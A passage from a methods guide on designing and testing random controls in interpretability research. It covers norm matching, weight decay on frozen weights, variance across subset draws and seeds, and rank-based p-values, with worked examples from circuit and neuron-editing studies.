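Each of the norm rules can apply to the whole change or to each layer separately. As with the columns of a direct edit, two changes with the same total norm can be distributed differently. If the targeted set moves by 0.3 in layer 5 and 0.4 in layer 20, a control that moves by 0.48 in layer 5 and 0.14 in layer 20 has the same total norm of 0.5. If changes to early layers have larger effects, as the *DiaBlo* results suggest, the control has an advantage even though the total norms match.

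Per-layer matching fixes this by using a separate limit or rescaling factor for each layer, and it works only if the control has the same layer profile. Finer matching usually brings two interventions closer, as per-position matching did in five of the six comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. (The separate factors could also take a wider range of values, so the finer matching may not deserve all the credit.)

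Matching the norm in each layer also removes more of the selection's effect from the comparison. If the targeted weights in layer 20 move far because the data produce large gradients for them, holding the control to the same 0.4 makes it reproduce that large update. Total-norm matching suits a claim about the set as a whole, while per-layer matching suits a claim about particular weights within their layers. Reporting the norm for each layer takes little extra work and lets readers see whether the distinction matters.

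### Matching gradients at every step

Norm-matched comparisons of masked fine-tuning seem to be rare. *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a similar technique for image generation, but trained all the weights. It investigated why flow matching models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in small steps, sometimes reproduce their training images. Yin and colleagues replaced part of the gradient at each training step with one computed from different images of the same classes, and measured how often the model copied ten chosen target images.

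The replacement could have worked only because it changed the gradient's length, so the experiment included two controls. The random-direction control adds a new random vector to the original gradient at every step, in place of the difference between the altered and original gradients. For each parameter tensor (a single weight matrix or list of biases), the random vector has the same norm as that difference. The gradient-norm control keeps the original gradient's direction but multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so that its total norm equals that of the altered gradient.

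The table shows the percentage of generated images that copied a target after the targets were removed from the training data. One column is for a model that was trained on repeated images and received gradients from varied ones, and the other is for the reverse.

| Gradient | Repeated images | Varied images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.685 | 0.523 |
| Part replaced | 1.732 | 1.622 |
| Random direction | 2.408 | 0.636 |
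| Norm only | 2.424 | 0.674 |

The norm-only control reproduced 27% of the effect in the first column and 14% in the second. Most of the effect therefore came from the content of the replacement gradient. The result held for eight independently trained pairs of models.

However, the gradient-norm control is weaker than it looks because these models were trained with AdamW. Yin and colleagues point out that matching gradients does not match the resulting weight updates. If every gradient in a run is 8% longer, the numerator and denominator of Adam's update both grow by about 8%, so the steps barely change. The longer gradients affect the steps only if the factor varies over time or changes gradient clipping. To match the steps, a researcher has to rescale each update after the optimizer computes it.

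Matching the length of every step controls how much the weights move during training, but it still wouldn't match the final update norm, which also depends on how much of that movement cancels out. In the idealized Adam example, both sets take 500 steps of length 0.001, yet one ends with an update norm of 0.5 and the other with 0.022.

Yin and colleagues also rescaled a weight change after training. They trained pairs of models with and without the target images, took the difference between each pair's final weights, and added multiples of it to the model trained without the targets. Copying was 0.33% with none of the difference added, 1.30% with half, 2.52% with all of it and 3.71% with one and a half times the difference. The smooth rise supports rescaling as a method, at least for this kind of model and over this range. Adding a random change with the same norm as the full difference gave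 only 0.38%.

That last figure shows that distance alone has little effect. But a random direction is a much weaker control than a trained random subset, because training finds a useful direction within almost any subset, as the random masks show. A localization claim therefore needs a control that trains a randomly chosen subset of weights, rather than one that only adds random noise of the same norm.

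### When the norm is part of the advantage

Matching the update norm can remove a real effect in training, just as matching can in ablation. The targeted set may move farther because the method chose weights that matter for the behaviour, which therefore receive large or consistent gradients.

In the one-step example, the targeted set reduces the loss 50 times as much as the random set when both use the same learning rate, but only 7 times as much when their update norms are matched. Both ratios are correct, but the first compares the sets under the same training recipe, while the second compares how much each reduces the loss per unit of distance its weights move.

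But a large update norm can also be unrelated to the behaviour. Weights can move far because they affect every output, or because a neuron with large activations gives them large gradients under plain gradient descent. If researchers don't match the norms, they also count the effect of this movement as evidence for the targeted set. Neither the matched nor the unmatched comparison can show on its own whether the large norm is related to the behaviour.

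The better option is to report the effect against the norm for both sets. The researcher measures the behaviour at several checkpoints in each run, plots it against the update norm at that point, and marks where each run ended. The curves can then show several patterns:

- **The curves coincide, but the targeted run ends farther along.** The selection found weights that travel farther under this recipe. Random weights would do as well if they moved as far.
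- **The targeted curve is higher at every norm.** The targeted weights change the behaviour more for a given distance, which is evidence for the choice of weights.
- **The targeted curve is higher at first, but the random curve catches up.** The targeted weights offer a shorter route, but the behaviour can also be changed elsewhere.

The third pattern is plausible because runs with random masks and well-tuned learning rates tend to end far from their starting weights. In that case, comparing only at the targeted set's norm would stop the random runs before they caught up, so they need to continue past that norm, at learning rates high enough to pass it.

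*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports two points on such a curve, for activations instead of trained weights. It shifted the activations of neurons linked to one language towards their average in other languages. The control shifted random neurons, matched by layer and number, by the same number of standard deviations and then by half as many. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full control shift scored 0.013 on the paper's measure of damage, which is about 1% of the targeted effect, and the half shift scored 0.006.

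Halving the shift roughly halved the control's damage, and the same happened in a second model, where the damage fell from 0.010 to 0.005. This suggests that the damage depends on the size of the shift, contrary to what the paper concludes. The paper's main conclusion still stands. If damage kept growing in proportion to the shift, random neurons would need a shift about a hundred times as large to do as much damage as the targeted ones, so no plausible error in matching could explain the gap.

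Euclidean distance is also an imperfect way to compare updates. A change of 0.01 is large for a weight of 0.02 but small for a weight of 0.5, so two sets with equal update norms can differ greatly in how much they changed relative to their starting weights. Reporting the norm of each set's starting weights alongside the update norm lets readers check for this.

### Weight decay on frozen weights

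All these comparisons assume that the frozen weights stay frozen. Masking the gradient may not ensure that. Many training recipes use weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and AdamW applies it separately from the gradient. Its update is

w ← w − ηλw − η × (Adam's step)

where λ is the strength of the decay. For a masked weight the gradient is zero, so Adam's step is zero as well. The middle term remains, and the weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step. Software may skip a tensor that has no gradient at all, but a tensor that is only partly masked still has a gradient, with zeros in it.

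Each frozen weight shrinks only slightly, but there are so many that their combined change can be large. A billion frozen weights with a typical size of 0.02 have a combined norm of about 632. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, 500 steps shrink them all by 0.05%, a change with a norm of 0.32. The 10,000 trainable weights in the earlier example moved by 0.022 to 0.5, so the frozen weights could move farther than the trainable ones.

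The leak also grows with the learning rate, so it can differ between sets if the learning rate is tuned separately for each. If the control trains at 10⁻³, its frozen weights shrink by nearly 5%, a change with a norm of about 31. A random control could then look effective or harmful because the whole model had shrunk.

Older versions of Adam can move frozen weights even more, because they add the decay to the gradient inside the optimizer, after masking, and then normalize the sum. A frozen weight can then take full-sized steps towards zero. Momentum can also move frozen weights if a run starts with an optimizer state saved from earlier training, because the running averages may still be nonzero.

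To check that training changes only the weights in the mask, the researcher saves a copy of the starting weights, runs one training step and counts the weights outside the mask that differ from the copy. The count should be exactly zero, and the researcher should repeat the test at the end of training. As a second check, the update norm over the whole model should equal the norm over the trainable set.

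If the check fails, there are three simple fixes. The easiest is to set weight decay to zero for both sets, and Yin and colleagues trained without it. The second is to copy the original values back into the frozen weights after every step. The third is to keep the frozen weights out of the optimizer entirely, as Xu and Zhang do by storing the trainable changes in a separate sparse matrix and adding them to the original weights. Any weight decay then shrinks the changes towards zero, which moves the model back towards its starting point, whereas ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights themselves. Both sets therefore need the same implementation for their norms to be comparable.

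## Variation across subset draws and training seeds

A random control that matches the targeted set in size, layers and update norm is only one of many sets that would match. The subset draw is one of several sources of variation. Training the same weights again produces different final values, new test questions change every score, and a search on different data may select a different targeted set.

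| Source of variation | Ablation or direct edit | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Subset draw | Yes | Yes |
| Training seed | Only if the search uses a trained tool | Yes |
| Test questions | Yes | Yes |
| Data used for the search | Yes, in the targeted set | Yes, in the targeted set |

Ablating the same heads twice on the same questions gives the same result, apart from tiny numerical differences and any randomness in text sampling. Repeating a masked fine-tuning run may give a different result.

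The results of an ablation study can still depend on the seed used to train its sparse autoencoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trained autoencoders with five different seeds and compared the selected features from each with 200 random sets of the same size. It scored each set by how much of a layer's variance the set could reconstruct. In one layer of the image model DINOv2, the selected features beat all 200 random sets with one seed and only 32 with another. In a different layer, they beat all 200 with every seed. Testing a single autoencoder per layer, even with 200 random draws, could not have shown that the result varied with the seed in only one of these layers.

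Variation between test items is easy to mistake for variation between subsets. In the vision-language study by Kadir and Sonntag, one selected set of heads had a steering score of 0.148, with a 95% interval of 0.114 to 0.183 over 400 test items. That interval describes how this set's score might change with new items. The scores of random sets with the same layer profile had a standard deviation of about 0.26, estimated from the interval around their mean, so the narrow interval does not indicate how another set of heads would score.

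### Nine draws from the same layers

Yongzhong Xu measured the variation between subset draws in an appendix to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. He used the same task as on GPT-2, continuing a repeated pattern of tokens, but with larger models. For each model, he identified all the heads that passed a loose test for induction (11 in Pythia 1B) and removed an equal number of other heads from the same layers. The main experiments had used one random draw per control, and the appendix added eight more.

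| Accuracy (%) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads removed | 4.05 | 1.00 | 4.80 |
| Original random draw | 36.05 | 0.90 | 6.55 |
| Mean of eight further draws | 8.02 | 1.12 | 6.73 |
| Standard deviation of the eight | 8.20 | 0.40 | 3.49 |
| Range of the eight | 0.65–28.30 | 0.75–1.95 | 3.85–15.60 |

In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the original draw was typical. In Pythia 1B, its result was higher than those of all eight other draws, and removing its 11 random heads made the model nine times as accurate. Xu tested several of these heads as possible causes. Removing them by themselves did not reproduce the jump, and leaving them out of the random set did not prevent it.

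Removing the 11 targeted heads took Pythia's accuracy to 0%, below all nine random draws, so the claim that those heads matter holds. But the size of the contrast depends heavily on the draw. The lowest draw, at 0.65%, would have suggested that random heads from these layers carry 84% of the ability. Excluding the highest, the eight further draws average 5.1%, close to the intact model's 4.05%. Removing random heads usually seems to have little effect on accuracy, but occasionally it has a large one.

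The choice of test sequences can't explain this spread. With 2,000 sequences and an accuracy near 8%, it contributes a chance error of about 0.6 points, compared with a standard deviation of 8.20 between draws. OLMo's accuracies are so low that a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative change. Its baseline of 1% is 20 correct sequences, and the further draws ranged from 15 to 39, so the best draw nearly doubled the baseline.

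Including the original Pythia draw would raise the mean from 8.0% to 11.1% and the standard deviation from 8 to about 12. If a surprising first result prompts more draws, the new draws alone give a fairer estimate of the average. The researcher should still report the first result, because it shows that such values occur.

### When one draw looks harmless

Xu advises that a single draw is adequate when its effect is small and one-sided, meaning that the control stays near the baseline as expected. Otherwise he recommends at least five draws. This advice matches his OLMo result, but a researcher who follows it has to judge the spread from a single number. A draw near the baseline could come from a distribution in which every draw is harmless or from one in which an eighth of draws do severe damage.

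*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper on more complicated tasks, contains examples of both. Xu first compared each set of five targeted heads with one layer-matched random draw, then with ten. The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Model and task | Targeted heads | One random draw | Ten draws, mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, next item in a series | −38.1 | −3.4 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
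| OLMo 1B, next item in a series | −80.5 | −40.7 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMo 1B, who received an object | −32 | +5 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| OLMoE, who received an object | −18 | −0.6 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Pythia 1B, a later year | −68.6 | less than 1 either way | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The top row is a counterexample to the advice. A drop of 3.4 points is small and in the expected direction, and it makes the targeted heads look 11 times as important as random ones. Over ten draws, the ratio falls to 1.8. Individual draws ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, so at least one random set did nearly twice the damage of the targeted heads.

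Xu attributes this kind of spread to layer 0, whose heads do essential processing of the input. That explanation fits OLMo on the same task, where all five targeted heads are in layer 0, but not Pythia, whose targeted heads are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. For Pythia, a more likely explanation is that one or two of the other heads in those layers are critical. Each layer has seven heads left to draw from, so a random set has only a one-in-seven chance of including a particular critical head.

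Ratios make the problem worse. For the OLMo heads in the third row, the paper first reported an infinite ratio because its one random draw had improved accuracy. With ten draws, the ratio was 4.8, although a later summary in the paper still lists it as infinite. The OLMoE ratio went from 30 to 34, but the control mean is −0.5 with a standard error of 1.6, so the true mean could be zero and the ratio has no stable value. The difference of about 17 points is more reliable.

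On the last task in the table, completing a sentence with a year later than the one given, a single draw would have been enough, but that was clear only after running the other nine.

Five draws are often too few as well. In Pythia's induction sweep, one of the eight further draws was extreme. If that is the true rate, the chance of seeing no extreme draw is 88% with one draw, 51% with five and 7% with twenty. Each extra draw of an ablation needs only another pass through the test set, so there is little reason to stop at five. Kadir and Sonntag ran 250 draws for their two most promising sets of heads.

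A researcher also can't assume that a spread found with one intervention applies to another. When Kadir and Sonntag stopped random sets of heads from attending to the image, the results had a standard deviation of only about 0.007. When they redirected the attention of random sets with the same layer profile, the scores in one group of 20 spanned as much as 1.1. Both measures are differences between probabilities, so scale doesn't explain the contrast.

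### New draws or repeated runs

In masked fine-tuning, every control costs a training run, so researchers have to decide how to use a limited number. Let σ²_subset be the variance between random subsets in their long-run average results, and let σ²_train be the variance between training runs on the same subset. If a researcher draws m subsets and trains each one r times, with a fresh training seed for every run, the variance of the control mean is

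σ²_subset/m + σ²_train/(mr)

The second term depends only on the total number of runs, mr, so for a fixed budget it is the same however the runs are divided between subsets and seeds. The first term shrinks only when more subsets are drawn. Training a single subset with more seeds makes the estimate for that subset more precise, but the variance of the control mean never falls below σ²_subset.

The figures below are the standard errors of the control mean, in points, achievable with twelve runs under two invented sets of standard deviations.

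| Use of twelve runs | Subset SD 6, training SD 4 | Subset SD 4, training SD 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 subsets, one run each | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 subsets, two runs each | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 subsets, four runs each | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 subset, twelve runs | 6.1 | 4.4 |

New subsets win even when training runs vary more than subsets do. (In ablation the second term disappears. With Pythia's standard deviation of 8.20, the standard error would be 2.9 points for eight draws and 1.2 for fifty.)

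The formula requires a new training seed for each run. If every run uses seed 1, and seed 1 happens to give a favourable data order, all the controls benefit, and averaging over more subsets will not remove that benefit. Training the targeted set with the same seeds as the controls removes the part of this error common to both.

Some repeats are still necessary, because the top row of the table can't separate its two components. Single runs on different subsets would have a standard deviation of 7.2 in both columns. In the sycophancy study by Chen and colleagues, random heads gave a standard deviation of 7.37 over five repetitions, which is compatible with either column. If most of the variation comes from training, the targeted result is also unreliable and needs more runs of its own.

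Training some subsets twice, with different seeds, is enough to separate variation across subset draws from variation across training seeds. Suppose three random subsets are each trained twice, and the score improves by 10 and 14 points for the first subset, 3 and 5 points for the second, and 17 and 11 points for the third.

1. For each subset, square the difference between the runs and halve it. This gives 8, 2 and 18, with an average of 9.3, which estimates σ²_train.
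2. Average the two runs of each subset, which gives 12, 4 and 14. The variance of these averages is 28.
3. Subtract half of σ²_train, because averaging two runs leaves that much training variation behind. The remaining 23.3 estimates σ²_subset.

The standard deviations are therefore about 4.8 points between subsets and 3.1 between runs. Three subsets are too few for a reliable estimate. With small samples, the subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate, which means only that no difference between subsets was detectable. A more realistic plan is 20 subsets with one run each, plus a second run for five or more of them.

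### Averaging the target and the controls alike

Researchers often train the targeted set several times and report the average, but train each random subset only once. Ranking that average among the single results is unfair because averaging has removed much of the training variation from only the targeted result.

With a subset standard deviation of 4 and a training standard deviation of 6, single-run controls have a standard deviation of 7.2, while controls that are each averaged over five runs have a standard deviation of 4.8. If a targeted five-run average is 12 points above the control mean, it is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean when correctly compared with five-run controls, but only 1.7 when compared with single-run controls, so a real effect can look like chance variation. Comparing a single targeted run with averaged controls understates the spread expected of single runs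 and produces false positives.

Each control draw needs as many runs as the targeted set, summarized in the same way. With 20 control draws, five runs each means 100 control runs. Two runs each means only 40, which is still enough to separate the variance across subset draws from the variance across training seeds. If each control has only one run, the fair comparison is with a single targeted run, chosen before anyone sees the results.

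Reporting the best or the median run creates a similar problem. *CircuitLens* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems chosen with a circuit-based score, and others on random problems, using several training seeds. It then removed 46 heads from the median-seed models to measure how much of the chosen problems' advantage disappeared. The paper notes that this loss can exceed the average advantage over five seeds, so dividing the loss by that average could suggest that the heads account for more than 100% of the advantage. Its comparison with six layer-matched random sets avoids this mismatch if those ablations used the same median-seed models, but the result then applies only to that seed.

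Estimating the average gap differs from a rank test, which places the target among individual draws. Extra targeted runs make the estimate more precise even if each control has only one run. In the first column of the table, the mean of 12 single-run controls has a variance of 4.3. One targeted run adds 16, for a standard error of 4.5 points, while four targeted runs add only 4, which lowers the standard error to 2.9. Because there is only one targeted set, repeated training is the only way to reduce its share of the error.

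### Repeating the selection

All these calculations treat the targeted set as fixed, but it came from a search on a limited number of examples, and another sample might have produced a different set. More random draws can't measure that variation, because they change only the control.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B change when the data is resampled. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original data, with repeats allowed (bootstrap resampling), and ran the whole search on each. On average, two circuits shared 56.1% of their combined connections. If the circuits are equal in size, each shares about 72% of its connections with the other, so more than a quarter would change with a new sample.

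A bootstrap dataset contains about 63% of the distinct examples in the original, so it may overstate the variation. Newly generated datasets gave an overlap of 79.0%. Part of the variation also comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, designed a score that made circuits at least as stable under new samples, and often more stable. They also found that differently worded versions of a task can use different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the wordings of a verb-agreement task fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap, so a larger sample of one wording would not reveal the other group's circuits.

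Other searches are far more stable. Searches on two random halves of Kadir and Sonntag's data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. For this method, the definition of the score matters much more than the sample. Changing the tokens whose attention the score measured, while keeping everything else the same, left a median of 49 heads in common.

To include this variation in a control experiment, the researcher resamples the search data, selects a new targeted set, draws new random controls that match it, and measures the gap on separate test data. The new set needs new controls because its layer profile may differ. The test data must be separate because a search tends to pick units that look important partly by chance in its own sample. Repeating this procedure shows how much the gap varies and how much the targeted sets overlap. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap over at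 least 100 resamples and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In fine-tuning, a researcher can repeat the search that often but may have enough compute to train only a few of the resulting sets.

If the gap stays large while the membership changes, the method reliably finds effective units, but the list in the paper is only one of several that would have worked. Even when membership is stable, the units may not carry information specific to each input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a search on ten questions about capital cities that ranked the same neuron first for every question, and a repeat on ten new questions did the same. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 27% on the original questions and 24% on the new ones, but replacing their activations with values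 from other questions changed almost nothing. The search reliably found neurons that the answer depends on, without any sign that they carry information about a particular city.

### Another pretraining seed

Pretraining also has a seed, which can set the model's starting weights and the order of its original training data. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* studied its effects using six training runs of the small story model, which has 51 million parameters. All six copies learned to recall the code word, but the search picked different heads in each. It chose four heads in layer 0 in one copy, and four to six heads in layers 5 to 7 in each of the other five.

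If the seed sets the starting weights, the 16 heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so "head 3" in one copy has no special relation to "head 3" in another. The difference between layers is more informative than the head numbers, but the lists probably make it look larger than it is. In the earlier test, one copy whose selected heads were in layers 6 and 7 depended at least as much on the four layer 0 heads picked in another copy as on its own selected heads.

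The paper concludes that both copies use those four heads. If the starting weights were independent, a match would be very unlikely by chance, because there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from 16. A simpler explanation is that the copy with selected heads in layers 6 and 7 depends on layer 0 as a whole, but this is untested because there was no layer 0 control. The two copies had also trained for different lengths of time when the paper compared them, so some of the contrast may reflect the stage of training.

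A pretraining seed can therefore change which layers a task depends on and how widely the task's computation is spread, and perhaps how well the model generalizes. The copy that used both early and late layers reached 66% on a harder version of the recall task, compared with 33% for the one that relied on layer 0.

None of this weakens a claim about one published model, because its weights are fixed. A claim that a behaviour is located in certain layers in transformers of a certain kind needs to be tested on several independently trained copies, with a new search and new random controls in each. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) calls for the same with circuits in general, and it matches heads across copies by their attention patterns rather than by their arbitrary head numbers. For most large models only one pretrained copy exists. Xu lists this as a limitation of his results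 on all the larger models, and more random draws within that copy would not remove it.

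## Testing and reporting against the random distribution

Suppose a researcher ablates a targeted set and 19 matched random sets, and the targeted set does the most damage. If the search method had found nothing useful, its set would be one more random draw, and each of the 20 sets would be equally likely to do the most damage. The targeted set would do so by chance one time in 20, which is a p-value of 0.05.

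### The rank test

Let m be the number of random draws, and let b be the number that do at least as well as the targeted set. In an ablation, doing well means doing damage. Then

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

This is the probability that a set with no special merit would rank at least as high as the targeted set. The 1s are added to include the targeted set in the counts.

Many researchers use b/m instead, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, a paper on statistics in genetics. They proved that under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, b/m counts both b = 0 and b = 1 as significant, so its false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which would mean that no random set could ever do as well.

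With m random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), however large the effect is. The minimum is about 0.17 with five draws, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99. In one of his steering experiments, Zhou added a "fear" direction to the model's activations, which raised the share of unsafe buildings the model flagged by 0.622. The best of five random directions raised it by only 0.108, but the p-value was 0.167 because five draws cannot give a lower one.

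With the minimum of 19 draws, the p-value also can't reach 0.05 if even one random set does as well as the target. Suppose 2% of all random sets would do at least as well. All 19 draws will then fall short of the target 68% of the time. With 99 draws, up to four can do at least as well as the target, and the p-value will be 0.05 or lower about 95% of the time.

### Exchangeability

The formula assumes that the targeted set and the random sets are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping the targeted set with any random one would leave the probabilities of the results unchanged. The random sets must therefore be drawn from the same pool as the targeted set and receive the same intervention and number of training runs. The researcher must also choose the targeted set without looking at the test data.

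Excluding the targeted units from the controls breaks this assumption. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the rank test is valid when the allowed reshufflings of the data form a group. In a group, applying two allowed reshufflings in a row always gives another allowed one. Drawing a control amounts to reshuffling the label "targeted" over the pool. Reshufflings that move the label off every targeted unit do not form a group, because a second one can move the label back onto some of those units.

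The error can be large when the pool is small. Suppose a layer has 12 heads, only one of which matters, and a useless search method picks 5 at random. It will include the important head 42% of the time. When it does, controls that exclude the 5 chosen heads can't contain the important one, so the method beats every control and gets the smallest possible p-value. Its false-positive rate is therefore 42% instead of 5%. If the controls can overlap the target, they also include the important head 42% of the time, and the method gains no advantage. For a target that makes up 1% of the pool, the problem arises only 1% of the time.

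A rank test should therefore draw its random sets from the whole pool, including the targets, unless the targeted set is a small share of the pool. The layer-matching procedure described earlier removes the targets before drawing, which is useful for measuring the size of a gap but makes the p-value approximate.

Repeated draws of the same set matter less. Phipson and Smyth show that these repeats make the formula slightly too cautious, by about 2% for a p-value near 0.05 when there are 1,000 possible alternatives to the observed set. When the matching rule allows only a few dozen sets, the researcher can test all of them.

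Ties count against the target because b includes random draws that match the target's score. This keeps the test valid but makes it conservative when many sets get the same score, for example when nearly every ablation leaves accuracy at zero.

### Beating a stated share of random circuits

A rank test shows whether the target looks like an ordinary draw. A researcher may instead want to show that the target beats a stated share of all random sets, such as 90%. If it beats exactly 90%, its number of wins in n independent draws follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of winning all n is 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 draws and 4.7% for 29, so showing at the 5% level that the target beats more than 90% takes at least 29 draws, and with only 29 the target must win them all.

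| Share of random sets to beat | Draws needed with no losses | Draws needed with one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The two tests can disagree. A set that loses to 70 of 1,000 random sets clearly beats more than 90% of them, but its rank p-value is 0.071.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built two binomial tests of this kind. The sufficiency test compares how closely a candidate circuit and random circuits reproduce the full model's performance when run alone. The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing each one. Each test used 100 random circuits and a share of 90%, so a candidate had to beat at least 96 of them. To build a random circuit, the team added random paths from input to output until the circuit had enough connections.

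They tested four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. One continues repeated text (induction), one identifies who received an object, one completes a sentence with a later year, and one predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. On sufficiency, the object and year circuits were significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. The induction and documentation circuits beat random circuits at 30% of the model's size. (A large random circuit may contain the whole candidate. If 20% of them do, no candidate should be expected to beat more than about 80%.)

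The partial necessity results depended on the pool from which the random circuits were drawn. All four circuits passed when the random circuits contained none of the candidate's connections. The documentation circuit failed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, and reporting only the first comparison would have hidden this failure.

To compute the removal score, Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with values from a slightly altered prompt. For the object and year circuits, removing the entire model this way did less harm than removing the candidate circuit alone. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero, and they concluded that removal damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

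A circuit can pass these tests and still contain unnecessary parts. The team could remove about half the connections in the year circuit, and about 20% of those in the object circuit, without making either much less faithful to the model.

Another of their tests checks whether the model's performance is statistically independent of what remains after the circuit is removed. The published algorithm calculates the p-value as b/m, and the paper reports a value of 0.000 for the year circuit. Adding one to both b and m would have ruled out a p-value of exactly zero.

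### Ranks, z-scores and standard errors

Some papers report a z-score, which is the difference between the target's effect and the mean effect of the random draws, divided by the standard deviation of the draws' effects. Converting a z-score to a p-value usually assumes that these effects are normally distributed. Ablation effects often aren't, because a few random sets include a critical component and the rest do almost nothing.

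In an invented example, 94 of 99 random ablations lower accuracy by 1 point, and the other five hit a critical head and lower it by 40 points. The targeted set also lowers it by 40 points, matching five of the 99 random draws, so the rank p-value is 0.06. The z-score makes the result look much rarer. The random draws have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 8.6, which gives the targeted set a z-score of 4.3. If the draws were normally distributed, a result that extreme would occur less than once in 100,000 draws.

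A skewed distribution can also hide a real effect. In Xu's seed sweep on Pythia 1B, the eight additional draws varied so much that even an ablation reducing accuracy to zero would have a z-score of only −0.98.

Rank-based tests don't assume a shape for the random distribution, but they discard the size of the gap between the target and the random draws. A target that narrowly beats 19 draws gets the same p-value as one that beats them by 50 points, so reports should give the rank alongside the target's effect and the median and range of the random effects.

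The standard deviation measures how much individual random sets differ, while the standard error of the random mean measures how precisely the researcher knows their average. The standard error shrinks as draws accumulate. Suppose 100 draws have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the target is 3 points above their mean. The standard error is 0.5, so the target is six standard errors above the mean. But if the results follow a bell curve, about 27% of random sets would still score higher than the target.

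A localization claim depends on the spread of individual random draws, because it means that an ordinary random set would not have done as well. The standard error is useful for estimating the average gap between the selected set and the random sets. A figure's caption should state whether the error bars show the spread or the standard error.

### Five random edits against repetition loops

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared selected edits with five random ones in each of four models from Google's Gemma 4 family. Models in this family tend to repeat themselves when writing long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, one model gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88.

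The team scored neurons by how strongly they seemed to promote the repeated word, then tried editing the high-scoring ones and kept the edits that worked best. The final edit to E2B, the smallest model, reverses the output of one neuron and triples that of another. The edit to E4B zeroes the output weights of three neurons, and the edit to 31B does the same to 1,062 neurons in one layer. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, and its edit switches off 3 of 3,840 experts.

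Lazaridis and colleagues finalized these edits, and five random ones per model, before the final test. Each random edit used the same layers, operation and number of units as the selected edit, but different units. The final test had six prompts, four of them rewordings of prompts from the search, and eight new sampling seeds. This gave 48 answers with the model's "thinking" mode on and 48 with it off. The table shows how many answers contained a loop, and its last column gives the result of the rank formula.

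| Model and thinking mode | No edit | Selected edit | Random edits, mean and range | Random edits at least as good | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, on | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) | 4 of 5 | 0.83 |
| E2B, off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| E4B, on | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| E4B, off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 26B, on | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) | 2 of 5 | 0.50 |
| 26B, off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) | 4 of 5 | 0.83 |
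| 31B, on | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 31B, off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) | 4 of 5 | 0.83 |

The selected edit beat every random edit in four settings: E4B in both modes, E2B with thinking off and 31B with thinking on. It was inside the random range for 26B in both modes and for E2B with thinking on. There were no loops to remove in E2B with thinking on or 31B with thinking off, so neither setting could have shown a benefit.

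Lazaridis and colleagues say that five draws are "not enough samples for a calibrated randomization test". Even if the selected edit beats all five, up to 45% of random edits could still do just as well, at the 95% confidence level. Where the selected edit did not beat the controls, they treat their scoring method only as a source of candidates.

The four models together provide more evidence than any one of them. When loops are summed over both modes, the selected edit had fewer than every random edit in E2B, E4B and 31B. If the selections were no better than random, the selected edit would rank first in at least three of the four models about 1.6% of the time. This criterion was chosen after the results were known, so the figure is only suggestive, but a researcher could plan such a test in advance.

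The wins have two other possible explanations. The controls did not match the selected neurons on activation or weight size, so the selected edits may have been stronger. Also, only the selected edits had come through a search that tested many edits on real outputs. To test the scoring method itself, the researcher would run the same search on randomly chosen candidates and compare the best edits from each search.

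The single-neuron edit in the paper's title shows why the final test needed new data. It removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers used to choose it. On 96 new answers, it only reduced loops from 6 to 4.

### A non-significant difference does not show equality

A high p-value can mean that two interventions have the same effect or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. For 26B with thinking on, two of five random edits did at least as well as the selected one. The 95% interval for the true share of random edits that do so runs from 5% to 85%, so the selected edit could be better than almost all random edits or no better than most of them.

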